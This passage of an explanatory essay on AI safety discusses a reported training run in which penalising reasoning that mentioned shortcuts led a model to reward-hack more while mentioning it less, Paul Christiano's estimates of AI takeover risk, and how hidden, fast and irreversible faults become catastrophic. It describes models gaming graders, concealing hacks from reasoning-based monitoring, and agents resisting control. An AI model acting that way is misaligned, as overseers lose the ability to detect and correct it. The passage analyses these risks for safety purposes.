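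Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a run with a penalty that took the model's reasoning into account. Mentions of shortcuts fell by 61% during the run, but features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Mentions stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop.

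If the number of hacks rose by the same 26%, every 100 hacks at the start became 126 by the end, and silent hacks rose from about 11 to about 46, roughly four times as many. Someone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought that hacks had more than halved.

This is over-optimisation of the measure used for detection. The developers wanted a model that takes no shortcuts, and they used reasoning that mentions none as a proxy. The proxy was fairly accurate at first, because the model's reasoning mentioned nearly nine in ten of its shortcuts, but it became less accurate once training optimised for it. The model need not have intended to deceive anyone, since training rewarded reasoning that left shortcuts out.

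Google could detect the problem because it could also check the solutions themselves. The run was small and not part of any released model, and the model's reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks at the end. Google cites the result as an example of why it does not penalise the content of its models' reasoning. That policy protects the reasoning from direct pressure, but not from the weaker pressure that arises when developers repeatedly keep versions whose reasoning looks clean and discard the rest.

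### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback who recently joined OpenAI's board, thinks little time is left. In lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano means AI systems pursuing goals would run the world as people do now, and anyone who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as one person trying to stop the US military.

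His reason is closely related to over-optimisation. According to *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026), he worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading.

*OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports an estimate by Paul Christiano. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he also gives a one-in-three chance that, if nobody slows down, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year. If the two figures cover the same period, and a takeover requires such a system, they imply that he thinks the system would take over about 30% of the time. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises his view as being that pressing ahead at full speed carries a 50% chance of disaster.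 These figures are one well-informed person's judgement, and there is no record of similar events to check them against.

Christiano expects fixing reward hacks and building better graders to help for the next few generations of models. But he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving one another. People would then have to judge alignment research done by systems whose own alignment was in doubt, and independent measures are hardest to find for that kind of work.

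Christiano disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about where the danger would arise. Slow adoption by hospitals, courts and companies limits what a system can do through them. Christiano argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still acquire abilities that people would have little chance of competing with or controlling. If so, most of the dangerous change could happen before slow institutions had any effect on it. That scenario depends on AI greatly speeding up its own development. In October 2026 Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, though parts of the work were becoming automated with people still involved. That finding is evidence against the shortest timescales, but it covers only one company at one time.

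Christiano also doubts that developers who noticed a problem would be free to stop. If another country stole a powerful system while it was improving rapidly, its developers might feel unable to slow down even if they saw their models going wrong. He wants them to pause work on better algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets.

### When a correctable fault becomes a catastrophe

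The lasting damage a fault does before developers correct it is roughly the product of four quantities: the number of copies of the model running, the harmful actions each copy takes per hour, the hours until someone stops them, and the share of the harm that nobody can undo. Suppose a thousand copies of the customer-service model each wrongly close one complaint an hour. If the company fixes the fault in three days, reopening the 72,000 complaints will be tedious but possible. If the fault stays hidden for seven months, the total will be about five million, and many of the customers will have given up.

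*Concealment* lengthens the time developers take to notice and correct a problem. A model may hide what it does, but a problem can also stay hidden because the measure used to detect it has become unreliable, or because it appears only in circumstances nobody tests.

Whether developers catch an exploit in time depends partly on how fast it spreads compared with how often they check. One that spreads in 27 minutes will usually have finished before the next daily review.

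Copies of a model share the same faults, so one mistake can appear everywhere at once, whereas people on a large staff make varied mistakes. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can also correct every copy at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, but nobody can recall a model whose weights people have already downloaded.

*Irreversible action* is the one condition necessary for a catastrophe. People can recover from hidden, fast and widespread faults, even very expensive ones, if they can undo the effects. If a single action can cause a ruinous loss, such as a nationwide blackout that kills many people, developers may have no earlier failure to learn from.

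The most serious irreversible action would be one that prevents further correction, because it would make every other fault permanent. Maier and colleagues expect heavy optimisation to favour agents that resist control, since restrictions keep an agent from some of the highest-scoring courses of action. That inference assumes that training produces agents that plan far ahead to raise their score, which the recent evidence does not show. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in its four incidents. Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests that Google designed to elicit sabotage, though in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading.

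Developers can limit irreversible actions before they have better evidence about motives. They can release a model to a few users first, restrict its access, and require a person's approval before it does anything that cannot be undone. An approval step can work even against unforeseen faults, because it depends on what the action would do, not why the model chose it. However, it slows the agent down, and it protects people only if the person giving approval understands what the action will do.
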